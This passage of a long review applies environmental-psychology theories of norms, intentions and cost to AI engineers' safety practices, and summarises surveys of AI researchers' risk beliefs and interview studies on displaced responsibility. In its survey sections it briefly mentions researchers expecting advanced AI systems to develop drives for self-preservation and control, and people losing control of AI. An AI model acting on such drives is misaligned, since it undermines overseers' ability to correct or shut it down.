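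The correlation between reported and actual behaviour was 0.73 for clearing forest and 0.61 for energy use, but only 0.29 for water use and 0.28 for waste, which includes recycling. Even a high correlation doesn't show that people report the right amount. If everyone claimed to recycle twice as much as they did, the correlation would be perfect.

These errors can bias a test of the theories in either direction. Random memory lapses weaken correlations, so the theories may predict behaviour better than they appear to. A wish to look conscientious strengthens correlations, because the same person exaggerates both the obligation they feel and what they do. Koller, Pankowska and Brick (2023), in *Identifying bias in self-reported pro-environmental behavior*, warn that the errors are often large enough to produce incorrect findings. As a rough illustration, if intention correlates at 0.52 with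 reported behaviour, reported behaviour correlates at 0.46 with observed behaviour, and intention has no other connection with what people do, then intention and observed behaviour correlate at only 0.24. Intention would then explain about 6% of the variation in observed behaviour, compared with 27% in reported behaviour.

A log of test runs would be the equivalent of a meter reading for engineers. Studies of developers that use only questionnaires have the same weakness as surveys about recycling. The problem may be worse for developers, because they might worry that an employer will see their answers.

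### Changing intentions changes behaviour less

Sheeran and Webb's *The Intention-Behavior Gap* points out that correlations throughout the field don't show what would happen if somebody strengthened people's intentions. Experiments can test this by giving a random half of the participants a treatment, such as a persuasive message, and comparing what the two halves do afterwards. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experiments in which the treatment had clearly strengthened intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour changed by 0.36. This means the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the untreated group, but did more of the intended behaviour than about 64% of them.

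Some of that 0.36 probably had nothing to do with intentions. Conner and Norman note that in 15 further experiments the treatments barely affected intentions but still changed behaviour by 0.20. Later reviews gave mixed results. In 25 experiments on diet and exercise, intentions changed by 0.64 and behaviour by 0.41. In 11 on exercise alone, intentions changed by 0.45 and behaviour by 0.15. Even so, treatments that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more, which suggests that intentions have some effect.

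Intentions predict behaviour less well when the goal is difficult. In one study that Conner and Norman describe, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people whose intentions had stayed stable and 0.27 among those whose intentions had not. Competing goals also weakened the link between intention and exercise in six of nine tests. An engineer who decides in January to test every version, then learns in March that the launch date is now earlier, has a competing goal and perhaps an unstable intention.

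An appeal to conscience probably changes behaviour less still, since it has to strengthen the personal norm before it can strengthen the intention.

### The case against the norm theories

The most negative assessment of norm activation theory and value-belief-norm theory comes from research on farming. Okumah, Martin-Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Determinants of Pro-Environmental Behaviour to Inform Land Management Policy*, pooled 109 papers to find out which theories governments should rely on when they try to change how farmers and foresters treat land. They tested how well the causal links proposed by each theory fitted the pooled results. The theory of planned behaviour fitted well, as did the attitude-behaviour-context model, Stern's idea that circumstances can outweigh attitudes. Both norm theories fitted poorly, and Okumah and colleagues suggest this is because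 they neglect circumstances and self-interest.

The comparison was less even than it appears. The attitude-behaviour-context model, as tested, had as many adjustable numbers as correlations to explain (zero degrees of freedom), so it would have fit any data perfectly. The data were also too sparse to test the effect of circumstances, which is the model's distinctive claim, so the analysis confirmed only a link between attitude and behaviour. The results for planned behaviour include the implausible finding that people with more perceived control did less once the model accounted for their intentions. Okumah and colleagues acknowledge that overlap between the variables may have distorted some of these estimates.

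Their simple correlations give the norm theories more support. Personal norm correlated with behaviour at 0.36, almost the same as attitude at 0.37, though the norm figure comes from only three samples. The theories failed on the order in which they arrange their variables, which is consistent with Klöckner's rejection of the strict chain. They may still be right that people who feel obliged do more, even if they are wrong about how the obligation forms.

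Klöckner defends the norm theories by noting that with a very large sample, even trivial departures from a strict chain, in which each variable affects only the next, count against the theory. A looser version, in which every variable may affect all the later ones, avoids this problem, but he concedes that no survey of this kind could prove it wrong, which is a serious weakness in a theory.

Personal norms explain some variation that the variables in the theory of planned behaviour miss, and the gains from adding them are modest but recur across studies. In Bamberg and Möser's model, the personal norm affected intention about as much as attitude did, after allowing for attitude and control. They cite a study of five environmental intentions in which adding the norm raised explained variation by one to ten percentage points. *The cross-cultural challenges of integrating personal norms* (2021),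 a meta-analysis of 255 samples from 50 countries, found that including personal norms moderately improved understanding of differences between cultures.

Klöckner also argues that personal norms last longer than attitudes and intentions, which can change within weeks. Once formed, a personal norm may guide someone for years, provided that something reminds them of the consequences and of their own responsibility. He cites an experiment on car use in which asking people for a personal commitment still had an effect five months after the campaign ended, especially when the campaign also disrupted their driving habits. If he is right, a one-time survey underestimates the influence of personal norms, because it cannot measure how often the same norm will produce a new intention.

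### The price of acting on a conviction

The low-cost hypothesis is another possible explanation for weak correlations. In *Green and Greenback*, Diekmann and Preisendörfer (2003) proposed that concern for the environment affects behaviour mainly when acting is cheap and convenient, and that concerned and unconcerned people behave more alike as acting becomes more expensive or inconvenient. A survey of 2,307 randomly chosen Germans supported this prediction.

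Surveys compare different acts, and an easy one such as recycling differs from giving up a car in many ways besides difficulty. Experiments can keep the act the same and vary only how much money it costs. Farjam, Nikolaychuk and Bravo (2019) ran one online with real money and found that environmental attitudes affected behaviour only when the cost was low. Wyss, Knoch and Berger (2022), in *When and how pro-environmental attitudes turn into behavior*, gave 1,536 people 25 choices each between a bonus that led to carbon emissions and a carbon-neutral option that paid nothing. For most participants, the bonus ranged from 20 cents to a dollar and the emissions from nothing to about nine kilograms. The researchers gave the choices real consequences by buying emission permits, which polluters could then no longer use.

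Participants also completed the standard questionnaire on the ecological worldview, the general belief in Stern's chain. It predicted their choices better when the bonus was small and when the emissions were large. People with more self-control acted more consistently with their worldview. The size of the bonus mattered even though nearly all participants could lose at most a dollar (students at a Swiss university played for up to ten francs). An engineer who asks to delay a release may risk a promotion, which could weaken the influence of her attitudes. But the harm she could prevent may also be larger, and the experiment suggests that this would strengthen their influence.

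Schwartz's bone marrow study fits the low-cost hypothesis less well, because joining the donor pool was not a trivial step and personal norms still mattered among women who accepted responsibility. The hypothesis may hold better for general concern about the environment than for an obligation to perform a particular act.

Florian Kaiser, Katarzyna Byrka and Terry Hartig have a simpler account of cost, which they published in 2010 and called the Campbell paradigm after the psychologist Donald Campbell. In their view there is no real gap between attitude and behaviour. A person's attitude is the amount of trouble they will take for a goal, and they act when the attitude outweighs the cost. Cost includes money, time, effort and other people's disapproval. Because chance also plays a part, the theory predicts a probability, *p*, that a person will act:

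ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = attitude − cost

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose that one engineer has an attitude score of 1 and another a score of −1. For a practice with a cost of 0, such as noting a known weakness in a model card, the formula gives the first engineer a 73% chance of doing it and the second 27%. For a practice with a cost of 3, such as asking for a delay, the chances are 12% and 2%. (The scores are invented.)

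The attitude makes the first engineer's odds about seven times the second's, however hard the practice is. Yet the gap between their chances shrinks from 46 percentage points to 10, because hardly anyone asks for a delay. A survey would find that attitudes predict the easy practice much better than the hard one, as the low-cost hypothesis says, even though the attitude's effect on the odds is the same for both. The gap also narrows when a practice takes more effort to avoid than to carry out. At a cost of −3, the chances are 98% and 88%.

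The two accounts make different predictions about what happens when an employer makes a safety practice easier. If the low-cost hypothesis is right, engineers' convictions will have more influence over whether they follow it. In the Campbell paradigm, the odds of following it rise by the same proportion for everyone, including those who care little. *The impact of attitudes and behavioral costs on environmental behavior*, a study of household recycling, describes a similar disagreement between theories in which the effects of difficulty and attitudes are added together and theories in which one changes the effect of the other.

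Critics call the Campbell paradigm circular because researchers infer an attitude from people's behavior and then use the attitude to explain that behavior. Kaiser and his colleagues reply that researchers can measure the attitude with questionnaires, including questions about past behavior, and use it to predict something separate, such as whether people choose a vegetarian lunch or how much electricity they use in a year. This reply works only if the behavior used to measure the attitude is distinct from the behavior it is meant to explain. If researchers measured engineers' "safety attitude" by asking whether they test their models, they could not then use that attitude to explain why the engineers test them.

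### Households, farms and offices

Most of this evidence is about people's private lives. About a third of Klöckner's data sets are about travel, and most of the others are about waste, energy, shopping or a mixture of everyday habits. One of his sources is a study of employees saving energy at work. Okumah and colleagues included several workplace studies, such as surveys of university staff and an experiment with group feedback on energy use, but they combined these with research on consumers and general environmental behaviour and did not report separate results for employees.

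Scaglioni and colleagues compared people at work with everyone else. They expected confidence to predict behaviour less well at work, where protecting the environment may cost people income. They found no significant difference. However, of the 24 samples that linked confidence to behaviour, nine consisted of farmers and only one of employees, 383 people in Pakistan who answered questions about saving energy. Many farmers can decide how to treat their land. An employee who switches off the lights doesn't need permission either, and saves the employer money. Neither has to persuade a manager to accept a delay, as an engineer adopting a safety practice might.

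Farm research also gives the clearest reason to doubt that results from one setting will hold in another. Okumah and colleagues report an average correlation between intention and behaviour of 0.61 for recycling and 0.47 for consumer choices such as green shopping and travel. For land management it was 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. That figure comes from a single study, because only seven of the 109 papers dealt with land management.

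## What do AI researchers believe about the risks?

In both norm theories, people feel obliged to act only if they believe that something they care about could be harmed. Surveys of AI researchers come closest to measuring this awareness of consequences among people who build AI. Most respondents take some kind of risk seriously, but the surveys give very different impressions of which risks concern them. One much-quoted result suggests that half the profession sees a real chance of human extinction, while another suggests that only 3% worry about it more than any other risk.

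### An open question to 4,000 researchers

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London report what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. In June and July 2024, they emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. They analysed 4,260 completed questionnaires, or 4.3% of the number invited.

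The main question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The researchers sorted each answer by hand into up to three of 51 categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, meaning a catastrophe that humanity could not reverse, came to 3.4%. Another 1.4% had no worries.

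The answers were sorted into 51 categories, so few could be large. A separate category, on whether people can control AI and align it with human values, had 4.0% of answers. Combined with existential risk, it would reach at most 7.4%, about the same share as jobs. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, also points to this category in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, but still concludes that fears about extinction are a small part of researchers' concerns.

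Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, all of which happen after a model is released. Karanam found that few respondents specified what kind of misuse they meant or who would commit it. An engineer with such a general worry may not connect it to her own work, whereas one who worries that a chatbot will help someone write convincing fraudulent emails knows what to test for. Fewer respondents named faults in the models themselves, such as bias (4.5%) or errors and unreliability (4.0%), which engineers can look for directly.

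### Worry alongside enthusiasm

The same researchers were optimistic overall. In the UCL survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks are greater. In a British government survey of the public, the figures were 57% and 28%. But when both groups picked possible harms from a list, they agreed on the top three: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime.

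Luye Bao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of about 8%. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, Bao's team statistically grouped people by their pattern of answers about risks and benefits. The largest group of scientists (40.9%) saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% of scientists were mainly positive, compared with 4.4% of the public, and 9.5% were sceptical, compared with 25.3% of the public. Almost no scientists were indifferent. A researcher's enthusiasm for AI is therefore a poor guide to whether they see dangers in it.

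Beliefs about where the technology is heading seem to affect which dangers people see. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. Of those surveyed, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. People who hold this view have less reason to fear losing control of today's models. In the UCL survey, 5% of those who considered AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. The second group worried more about hype (10%, against 2%).

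The AAAI survey also asked members to choose between two goals, and 77% favored designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. That result is less informative because the first option describes ordinary good engineering, which few people would reject.

### Familiarity with the arguments

Researchers may also be unworried because they have never come across the arguments for worrying. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* with a survey emailed to about 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Of the 111 people who responded (about 10%), 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", and only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

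Although 77% of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned, 43% agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks, so at least 20% agreed with both statements. They may have meant that the risk deserves attention but gets too much, or that other researchers should attend to it. Respondents could therefore agree that researchers should be concerned without being very concerned themselves.

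Field then asked how well people knew certain terms. A third had at most heard of the "AI alignment problem", the difficulty of making AI systems pursue what people want. The share was 58% for "scalable oversight", which covers ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, and 63% for "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on.

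These gaps seem less striking when compared with the answers about ordinary machine learning. About 43% of respondents were just as unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimisation", a basic idea in the theory of how models learn from data. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents expected advanced AI systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what "instrumental convergence" means.

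Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but the evidence is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate the risks, explaining about 5% of the variation. Familiarity with the three terms barely correlated (between −0.06 and 0.09) with agreeing that researchers should be concerned. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety, so their worry may have come before their familiarity.

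An experiment within the survey tested more directly whether warnings make people more concerned. Field randomly assigned each participant to read one of three warnings about advanced technology or, for comparison, an ordinary news article about AI. Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the data were too weak to show that the warnings had an effect. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the result gives employers little reason to expect one persuasive article to change many engineers' minds.

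### AI that does AI research

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited, in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. In 18 interviews, researchers said it would magnify the other risks, since faster progress would bring them all closer. In 17, they feared that AI would develop faster than regulators and other institutions could respond, or than people could understand it.

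The 20 out of 25 figure is weak evidence of what the profession as a whole believes. The team found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through conference workshops on related subjects, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. These people had thought about the question far more than most researchers have, and the team does not claim a consensus.

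Participants at leading AI companies said that colleagues regularly discussed AI systems improving themselves and that managers encouraged it. Academics described a culture of scepticism, and one said that researchers who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Social norms may therefore influence what researchers believe, or at least what they are willing to say. Interviewees also suggested that the difference may arise because people who expect rapid progress choose to join the companies, and because companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do.

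### What has changed since 2016

For years the best-known evidence came from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley that has polled AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives a full account of the organisation's 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading venues. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the organisers approached about 20,000 people, which implies a response rate of roughly 14%.

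Respondents' median probability that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Baobao Zhang and colleagues had run an earlier survey of authors at two conferences in 2019, published in 2022, and 524 of the 2,652 replied (20%). Those who replied gave a median probability of 2% that the long-term effects of AI that outperforms people at everything would be "extremely bad", such as extinction. The median for the same kind of outcome was 5% in each of the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023.

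Opinion about safety research has changed more. The share of AI Impacts respondents who wanted society to give it higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. In 2022, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, that date was 2047. When asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, about 35% of respondents in 2023 chose a slower speed, 27% the current speed and 39% a faster one.

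Surveys after 2023 can only be compared roughly with earlier ones because they asked different people different questions. The technology has also changed quickly. In 2023, the median respondent gave about even odds to the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were finishing many short research tasks on their own. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted the best model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026. The institute concluded from newer results that experts were substantially underestimating progress.

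Some researchers have also become more outspoken. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for ways to slow automated AI development if necessary. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which unease about the pace of development extended beyond safety campaigners. Measuring how far opinion has moved since 2023 would require a survey with a similar sample and the same wording. The 3% figure from the UCL survey, published in 2026, comes from responses collected in mid-2024, before coding agents took over much of the work at leading companies.

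### One profession, several pictures

The results below come from people in the same field, often authors at the same conferences. Another survey, by Michael and colleagues in 2022, covered computational linguistics researchers.

| Survey | Answers | Share of those invited | Task for the respondent | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 | 4.3% | Name one worry in their own words | 3% named existential risk |
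| Bao and colleagues | 2,352 | About 8% | Assess risks and benefits | 41% saw high risks and high benefits |
| Field | 111 | About 10% | Agree or disagree with a statement | 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
| Field and colleagues | 25 | 14% | Talk for 40 to 60 minutes | 20 put automated AI research among the worst risks |
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 | About 14% | Give a probability | Median of 5% or 10% for extinction or similar |
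| Zhang and colleagues | 524 | 20% | Give probabilities for five outcomes | Median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome |
| Michael and colleagues | 327 | 5% | Agree or disagree with a statement | 36% found an AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war plausible this century |

The form of the question explains much of the difference, because a researcher with the same beliefs can give answers that look very different in the two surveys. Suppose a researcher sees a 10% chance that AI will eventually end civilisation and is certain that it will flood the next election with fake videos. In the AI Impacts survey, she would be among those most worried about extinction. In the UCL survey, she may well write "fake videos", which would put her among the 97% who did not name existential risk.

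The AI Impacts survey supports this explanation. Respondents rated how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion (79%). A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh by the share who said it deserved extreme concern. When AI Impacts respondents could compare risks, their answers were much like those of the respondents in London.

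People who have never thought about the subject still give a number when asked for a probability. The medians of exactly 5% and 10% suggest that many chose a round figure to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Small changes in wording then have odd effects. AI Impacts asked one random group about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general, and 47% gave it at least a 10% chance. It asked another group only about cases in which people lose control of AI systems, and 51% did. The second outcome is included in the first, so it cannot be more likely. The difference could be chance, but the second figure should have been clearly lower if respondents had been weighing the causes separately.

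Grace and colleagues found that the form of the question had a larger effect on forecasts of timing. Respondents asked for the year in which AI would have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task put it 17 years away on average. Those asked for the probability at each of several listed years put it 34 years away. Wording has also affected answers in other surveys of existential risk. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) mentions a 2023 survey in which different wording changed respondents' estimates by a factor of 750,000.

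Risk estimates also depend on how a survey defines catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. Either a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses counted as a catastrophe, so a very costly cyberattack would qualify without killing anyone. This makes the result hard to compare with the AI Impacts figures, which sound far less alarming.

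Open questions also have weaknesses. Respondents give the answer that comes to mind first, which may reflect that month's news, and the researchers who sort the answers decide which ones express the same worry. Neither team was neutral about the subject. O'Donovan and colleagues say that AI safety research has favoured speculative risks over more immediate ones, and they describe AI Impacts as an organisation focused on existential risk.

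### Who answers, and who never gets the email

In most of these surveys, at least 85% of invitees did not respond. Some had reasons related to the subject. Scientific American reports that a former president of the AAAI declined to complete the AI Impacts survey because he objected to its framing. Grace and colleagues checked for bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates, but such a check cannot show whether people with different opinions also responded at similar rates.

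Uneven participation could change these numbers considerably, but it could hardly account for the whole difference between the two surveys. If people who think researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks were twice as likely as others to answer Field's survey, their true share among those invited would be about 63% instead of 77%. If they were three times as likely, it would be about 53%. In the UCL survey, if the people who fear extinction most were half as likely as others to reply, their true share would be just under 7%.

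Field's survey also allows a comparison of safety researchers, academics and people in industry. The figures are average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
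| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers answered the first three statements differently from the other groups, which is unsurprising because most of these researchers came from a single AI safety fellowship programme. People in industry were the most inclined to think that others exaggerate catastrophic risks, but the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time. They may have been thinking of everyday safety work, such as testing for faults that would annoy customers. But the averages are based on only 7 safety researchers and 14 people from industry, so one or two different answers could have changed the order.

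The larger surveys give conflicting results on whether researchers' views differ by employer. In the interviews, staff at leading AI companies took self-improving AI much more seriously than academics did. Yet Karanam reports that the share who worried most about existential risk, 3%, was about the same in universities and in industry. In the UCL survey, respondents from companies were more likely to worry about hype (7%, against 4%) and to think that the public worries too much.

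The findings most likely conflict because "industry" covers very different workplaces. Eleven of the 25 interviewees worked or had worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, while the UCL sample included people at any firm who had posted an AI paper. An engineer who builds a fraud detector for a bank may have more in common with a university researcher than with someone training a large chatbot.

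Engineers like the one at the bank are also the least represented in this evidence, because most of the samples consist of people who publish research. In the UCL survey, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Many machine learning engineers never write a paper, so they never receive the emailed survey invitations, and nobody knows whether they worry more or less than people who publish.

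### Beliefs about AI and beliefs about one's own model

The norm activation model concerns harm from a person's own acts or omissions. A researcher may believe that AI threatens democracy and also believe that the system she is building, which predicts when lifts need repair, threatens nobody. Nearly all of these surveys would record only the first belief, because their questions cover the distant future, the speed of progress, society's priorities, or what regulators should do.

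The AI Impacts survey came closest to measuring how researchers would choose their own work. Respondents read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI system may do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

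A belief shared by 77% of a profession is also of limited use for predicting who tests their models. Suppose that 77% of machine learning engineers thought researchers should be concerned, and that 14% did red teaming, the same share as among product staff in the survey by Smith and colleagues. Even if every red teamer held that belief, only about 18% of the engineers who held it would do red teaming. In the environmental research, where psychologists asked about awareness and behaviour together, the two correlated at only about 0.2.

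Almost none of the surveys asked what respondents did in their last project. For a start, it would be enough to ask whether their team ran safety tests on the last model it released, and how likely it is that somebody would have been harmed if the team had skipped them.

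## Do engineers regard safety as their own responsibility?

According to the norm activation model, an engineer who believes her system could hurt people still feels no obligation to act if she thinks preventing the harm is someone else's job. Surveys of researchers' beliefs about risk rarely cover whose job it is. The best evidence comes from interviews in which people who build AI systems explained who should deal with the harm those systems may cause.

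### Harm at another point in the chain

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people from companies, universities and open-source projects, including machine learning engineers, research scientists and project managers. All but one were men. Participants consistently acknowledged that AI can do harm, but almost always saw the remedy as the job of someone outside their own team.

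Widder and Nafus trace much of this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that a programmer can work on one without knowing the details of the others. For example, a camera system that detects intruders at a power plant may start as a published method. Somebody else turns the method into a free, pretrained model, and a third party adapts it to the plant's cameras.

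People who worked far from the final product tended to see their tools as neutral. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer produces gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." An engineer who had assembled a translation demo from existing components did not consider addressing bias his job, because he thought final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. Participants believed that control over harm grows as software gets closer to a particular use, yet those who worked closest to users also distanced themselves from them. A technical lead whose company made virtual reality software for defence clients was glad that program managers shielded him from customers.

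Privacy and narrow forms of bias were exceptions. Nearly half of the participants mentioned privacy laws or similar rules. Widder and Nafus argue that engineers attend to problems that the public already worries about and that fit into a defined task. This, and the fact that responsibility for privacy has usually already been assigned, may help explain why privacy ranked first both among the product staff Smith studied and in the code that Foalem's team searched.

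Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, found a similar pattern in Australia, except that practitioners kept some responsibility for themselves. They interviewed 21 practitioners, seven each from universities, the public sector and private companies. In the interviewees' accounts, lawmakers, employers and clients set the limits, practitioners build a product within them, and users and the system's own learning determine what happens next. One participant said the first question is always whether something is legal, while ethics is "nice to think about". Another relied on the employer's ethical motto but could not remember it.

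The same people knew that their clients seldom understood the technology, so they ended up making many decisions themselves. One worried that practitioners make trade-offs naively, based on their own experience, without seeing how those trade-offs affect others.

Engineers may feel more responsible for safety when they have contact with the people at risk. In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), a small interview study, developers said they were committed to preventing harm but passed the main responsibility to users. The one who worked on healthcare felt directly responsible for the well-being of some users, and so took the matter more personally than the rest.

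Such small samples cannot show how common each attitude is. The interviews also predate ChatGPT, and newer work has not replaced them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still cites Widder and Nafus for the claim that developers take responsibility only for the components they control.

### Many hands

Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem among public officials, and in 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing. She also identified three other barriers to accountability: treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. She and her colleagues later revisited the argument for machine learning (Cooper, Laufer et al., 2022).

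Most of the explanations that practitioners gave correspond to one of the four kinds of denial that Blamey described.

| Explanation | Example | What the speaker denies | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool is general | An optimisation method allows no abuse that ordinary machine learning doesn't | The need | Widder and Nafus |
| Users do as they like | Open-source developers can't control what people do with their code | That acting would work | Widder and Nafus |
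| Accidents happen | A patient might die despite a proper safety analysis, because the system is so complicated | That acting would have worked | Orr and Davis |
| There is no time for it | The working week includes no hours for responsible AI | Ability | Widder and Nafus |
| The client decides | Practitioners advise, but the choice is the client's | Responsibility | Orr and Davis |

Nissenbaum's barriers fit the same scheme, apart from ownership without liability, which is a legal arrangement and not something an engineer tells herself.

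An engineer who seems to deny responsibility may not be defending himself. In Schwartz's theory, a defensive person first feels obliged to act and then finds a reason not to. Widder and Nafus thought that the translation engineer was stating facts as he saw them. He had begun the interview by apologising that his project was too simple to help research on ethics, so he may never have felt obliged in the first place. The distinction matters to an employer because an engineer who has never considered bias part of her job may accept the responsibility once somebody tells her it is hers, while one who is defending herself may find another excuse.

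### Telling programmers that bias is their job

Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024), in *‘It wasn’t me’*, tested whether telling programmers who is responsible for correcting bias affects their intention to correct it. They randomly assigned 263 programmers in the United States to read one of two short texts about the views of "leading experts". In the first, the experts agreed that a programmer's role is mainly technical and that correcting bias is a task for specialised teams, companies and governments. In the second, they agreed that programmers share the responsibility. Participants then rated their intention to correct bias from 1 to 7.

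Participants who had read that programmers share the responsibility averaged 5.36, compared with 4.72 for the others. Nearly all of the difference came from participants who were more accepting of inequality between social groups, who averaged 5.02 if they had read this and 3.71 if they had not. It made little difference among more egalitarian participants (5.70 and 5.61), apparently because they already cared about the problem.

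Román Almánzar and colleagues conclude that stressing responsibility strengthens intentions. But every participant read one of the two texts, so the first text may equally have weakened them. If so, a manager who tells engineers to stick to the technical work could do more damage than one who says nothing. The second text also led participants to rate programmers as more capable of correcting bias, but those ratings did not help predict intentions once the analysis included responsibility, so perceived control probably does not explain the effect.

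The survey took about five minutes, and nobody checked whether the programmers later corrected anything. The texts shifted their intentions by about 0.4 standard deviations. In the experiments that Webb and Sheeran pooled, behaviour changed roughly half as much as intentions did, which would imply a change in behaviour of about 0.2 standard deviations here.

### High scores on a questionnaire

Many practitioners claim considerable responsibility when researchers ask about it in general terms. In *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, Murali Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) asked 51 people how responsible they felt for the ethical implications of the AI or software they developed. A substantial portion chose the upper end of a five-point scale. Most also said their personal values strongly influenced how they worked.

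Only three of the 51 respondents were AI developers and seven were data scientists, while about half worked in software development without AI. The team recruited them through its own contacts and online forums, and warns that respondents may have described their work too favourably. Differences between the samples could therefore explain why this survey's results seem more positive than those of the interviews.

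The ratings and the interviews can also both be accurate. A rating scale lets people claim a lot of responsibility without saying how much belongs to anyone else. When an interviewer asks about a particular project, they can name others who share the responsibility, such as a client, a supplier or a legal department. The engineer who made the translation demo could sincerely rate his responsibility for the ethics of his work in general as five out of five, and still expect the client to check this system for bias.

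Orr and Davis heard both attitudes from the same group of people. *Excuses, excuses* (2025), a philosophical article that re-examines existing interview studies using Thompson's and Nissenbaum's work, also finds both. It argues that developers see themselves as responsible for more than their role requires, but lack a professional community to scrutinise their choices and often work in places that make it hard to act on their convictions.

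Engineers' ratings of their responsibility for safety in general probably predict little about what they do. In the environmental research, people's views about a specific act predicted their behaviour far better than their general outlooks did. It would be more useful to ask engineers about a particular harm from a particular component, for example who should have checked before release whether a translation model refers to every doctor as a man.

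### The case of 1,386 signatures

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies publicly acknowledged a serious risk and asked the US government to help address it. *Pacing the Frontier*, which they signed, says that AI research may soon be automated, and that AI could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. It adds that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. It does not call for an immediate slowdown, but asks the government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make one possible.

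A psychologist might read this as displaced responsibility, in which the people building the technology see the danger and hand responsibility for it to the government. It might also be an accurate description of what an economist would call a collective-action problem, in which each party's best choice for itself leaves everyone worse off.

Suppose that two companies each decide whether to race or slow down, and that each ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Racing while the other slows is worth 4, slowing together 3, racing together 2, and slowing alone 1. Racing is better whether the rival slows (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1), so both companies race and end up with 2, although both would prefer the 3 they could get from a binding agreement. These incentives would be the same if one engineer had a stronger conscience.

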